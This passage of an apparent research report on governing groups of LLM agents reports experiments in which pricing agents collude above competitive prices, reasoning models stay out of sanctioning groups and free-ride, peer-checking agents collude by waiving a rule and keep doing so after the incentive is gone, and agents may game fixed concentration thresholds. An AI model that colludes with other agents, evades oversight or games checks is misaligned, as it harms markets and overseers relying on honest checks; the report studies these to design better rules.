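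The fines also give firms less incentive to change their output than their size suggests. A fine of 35% of profit doesn't change which output is most profitable, because it takes the same share at every level. A fine of 100% leaves a firm with nothing to gain from any output. So the incentive has to come from the prospect of escaping the fines later.

Another explanation is that the firms followed instructions. In every round, each firm received a notice with its status and advice to "diversify across commodities". The written ban also prohibited specialising, but it stayed the same whatever the firm had just done. A test with the notices and no fines would show how much the fines mattered. The researchers also chose the graph's settings after pilot runs, while the ban was a single fixed text.

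### An unannounced penalty

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, separated money from instructions more cleanly. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the market used in most of the pricing experiments described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. One intervention added a warning to the prompt that a regulator was watching. Another reduced the profits of sellers that overcharged, without telling them about the penalty. A third added a seller that chose its prices at random, close to 1.47. With a prompt that stressed profit, the averages over the last 50 rounds were:

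| Intervention | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Unannounced penalty | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 0 of 7 |

With only seven runs each, the difference between the warning and the penalty could be due to chance. Adding a third seller lowered the competitive price to 1.39, so part of its effect is ordinary competition. The agents' prices still ended up below that level, which a regulator might not want either.

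The penalty depended on each seller's overcharge, which was the difference between its price and the competitive price, multiplied by the units it sold. If both sellers kept charging the monopoly price, the penalty would eventually take 99% of the overcharge. Each would keep about 0.17 a round, less than the 0.22 it would earn at the competitive price. But smaller overcharges were penalised less heavily, so two sellers that knew the formula could both charge about 1.65 and keep about 0.27 each. A theorist who expected the sellers to know the formula and collude would therefore have predicted a price of 1.65, but the agents charged 1.51.

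The penalty moved prices in the predicted direction and worked better than that theory implies, even though the agents apparently never noticed it. Garra searched their written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they knew about it. The designer needed an accurate model of the market, because the formula uses the competitive price, but didn't need one of the agents. A real regulator would have to estimate that price from costs and demand.

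### Rules that agents can avoid or outlast

Agents in these experiments couldn't leave the regulated market, but some agents avoid the regulator when they have the choice. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a study of public goods games with costly sanctions, in which older-style language models contributed 69% to 94% of the time and reasoning models 27% to 63%. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) adds that the reasoning models often stayed out of the sanctioning group and free-rode on others' contributions.

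Preventing defection may therefore work better than punishing it. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of every trade did better than costly sanctions or a court. Agents can also write rules for themselves. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents agreed to settle a dispute over territory with a performance tournament. The losers stood down, although the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself.

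Removing a bad incentive doesn't always undo its effects. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies agents that check one another's work and have come to collude by waiving a rule that nobody can satisfy. They kept colluding after the incentive was gone. Erasing their memory of the interaction ended the collusion in all three models tested, but when only one part of that memory was erased, the collusion continued in eight of nine cases. A decision-theoretic model in which behaviour depends only on current payoffs would have predicted that removing the incentive would end the collusion.

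### When a rule changes the behaviour behind the forecast

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that a statistical model fitted under one policy can fail under another because people adapt to the new policy. A road network that Wolpert and Tumer describe shows how such adaptation can mislead a designer. Six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each trip has a travel cost of 83. A planner then builds a short cut between the routes. If everyone else kept to their old route, a driver who used the short cut would lower their cost to 81, so the road looks like an improvement. But that driver raises the cost of the other route to 93, which gives a second driver a reason to switch. At the new equilibrium, two drivers use each of the three possible paths, and all six have a travel cost of 92.

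Even with perfect data on the old traffic, the planner's forecast would still be wrong. A game-theoretic model does better because it recalculates the drivers' choices under the new layout. Lucas likewise recommended building models on what people want and can do, which a change of policy should not alter.

That remedy is less reliable for language models. A new rule usually reaches them as extra text in the prompt, which can change the preferences the designer measured earlier. In the two-server task, for example, an incomplete rule changed the choices even of the GPT-6 Luna agents it left free to decide. Garra's penalty avoided part of this problem because it changed only the profits the agents saw.

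Testing can find rules that work even when nobody could have predicted their effect. Researchers tried several remedies for the sepsis teams' lower safety scores and found that a safety lead and a written specification restored them. Designers of AI agents can test rules more easily than economic policymakers can, because they can run copies of the whole group under a new rule before adopting it.

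A short trial may still not show what agents do once they have learnt the rule's weak points. The governance graph uses market concentration as a sign of collusion, a link that held when firms had no reason to hide collusion. A fined firm can't regain good standing while its market's concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, is above 0.65. Two firms that split each product 77 to 23 would score just under 0.65 and pass, although a separate test of specialisation might still catch them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose testing the rules against agents that try to evade them.
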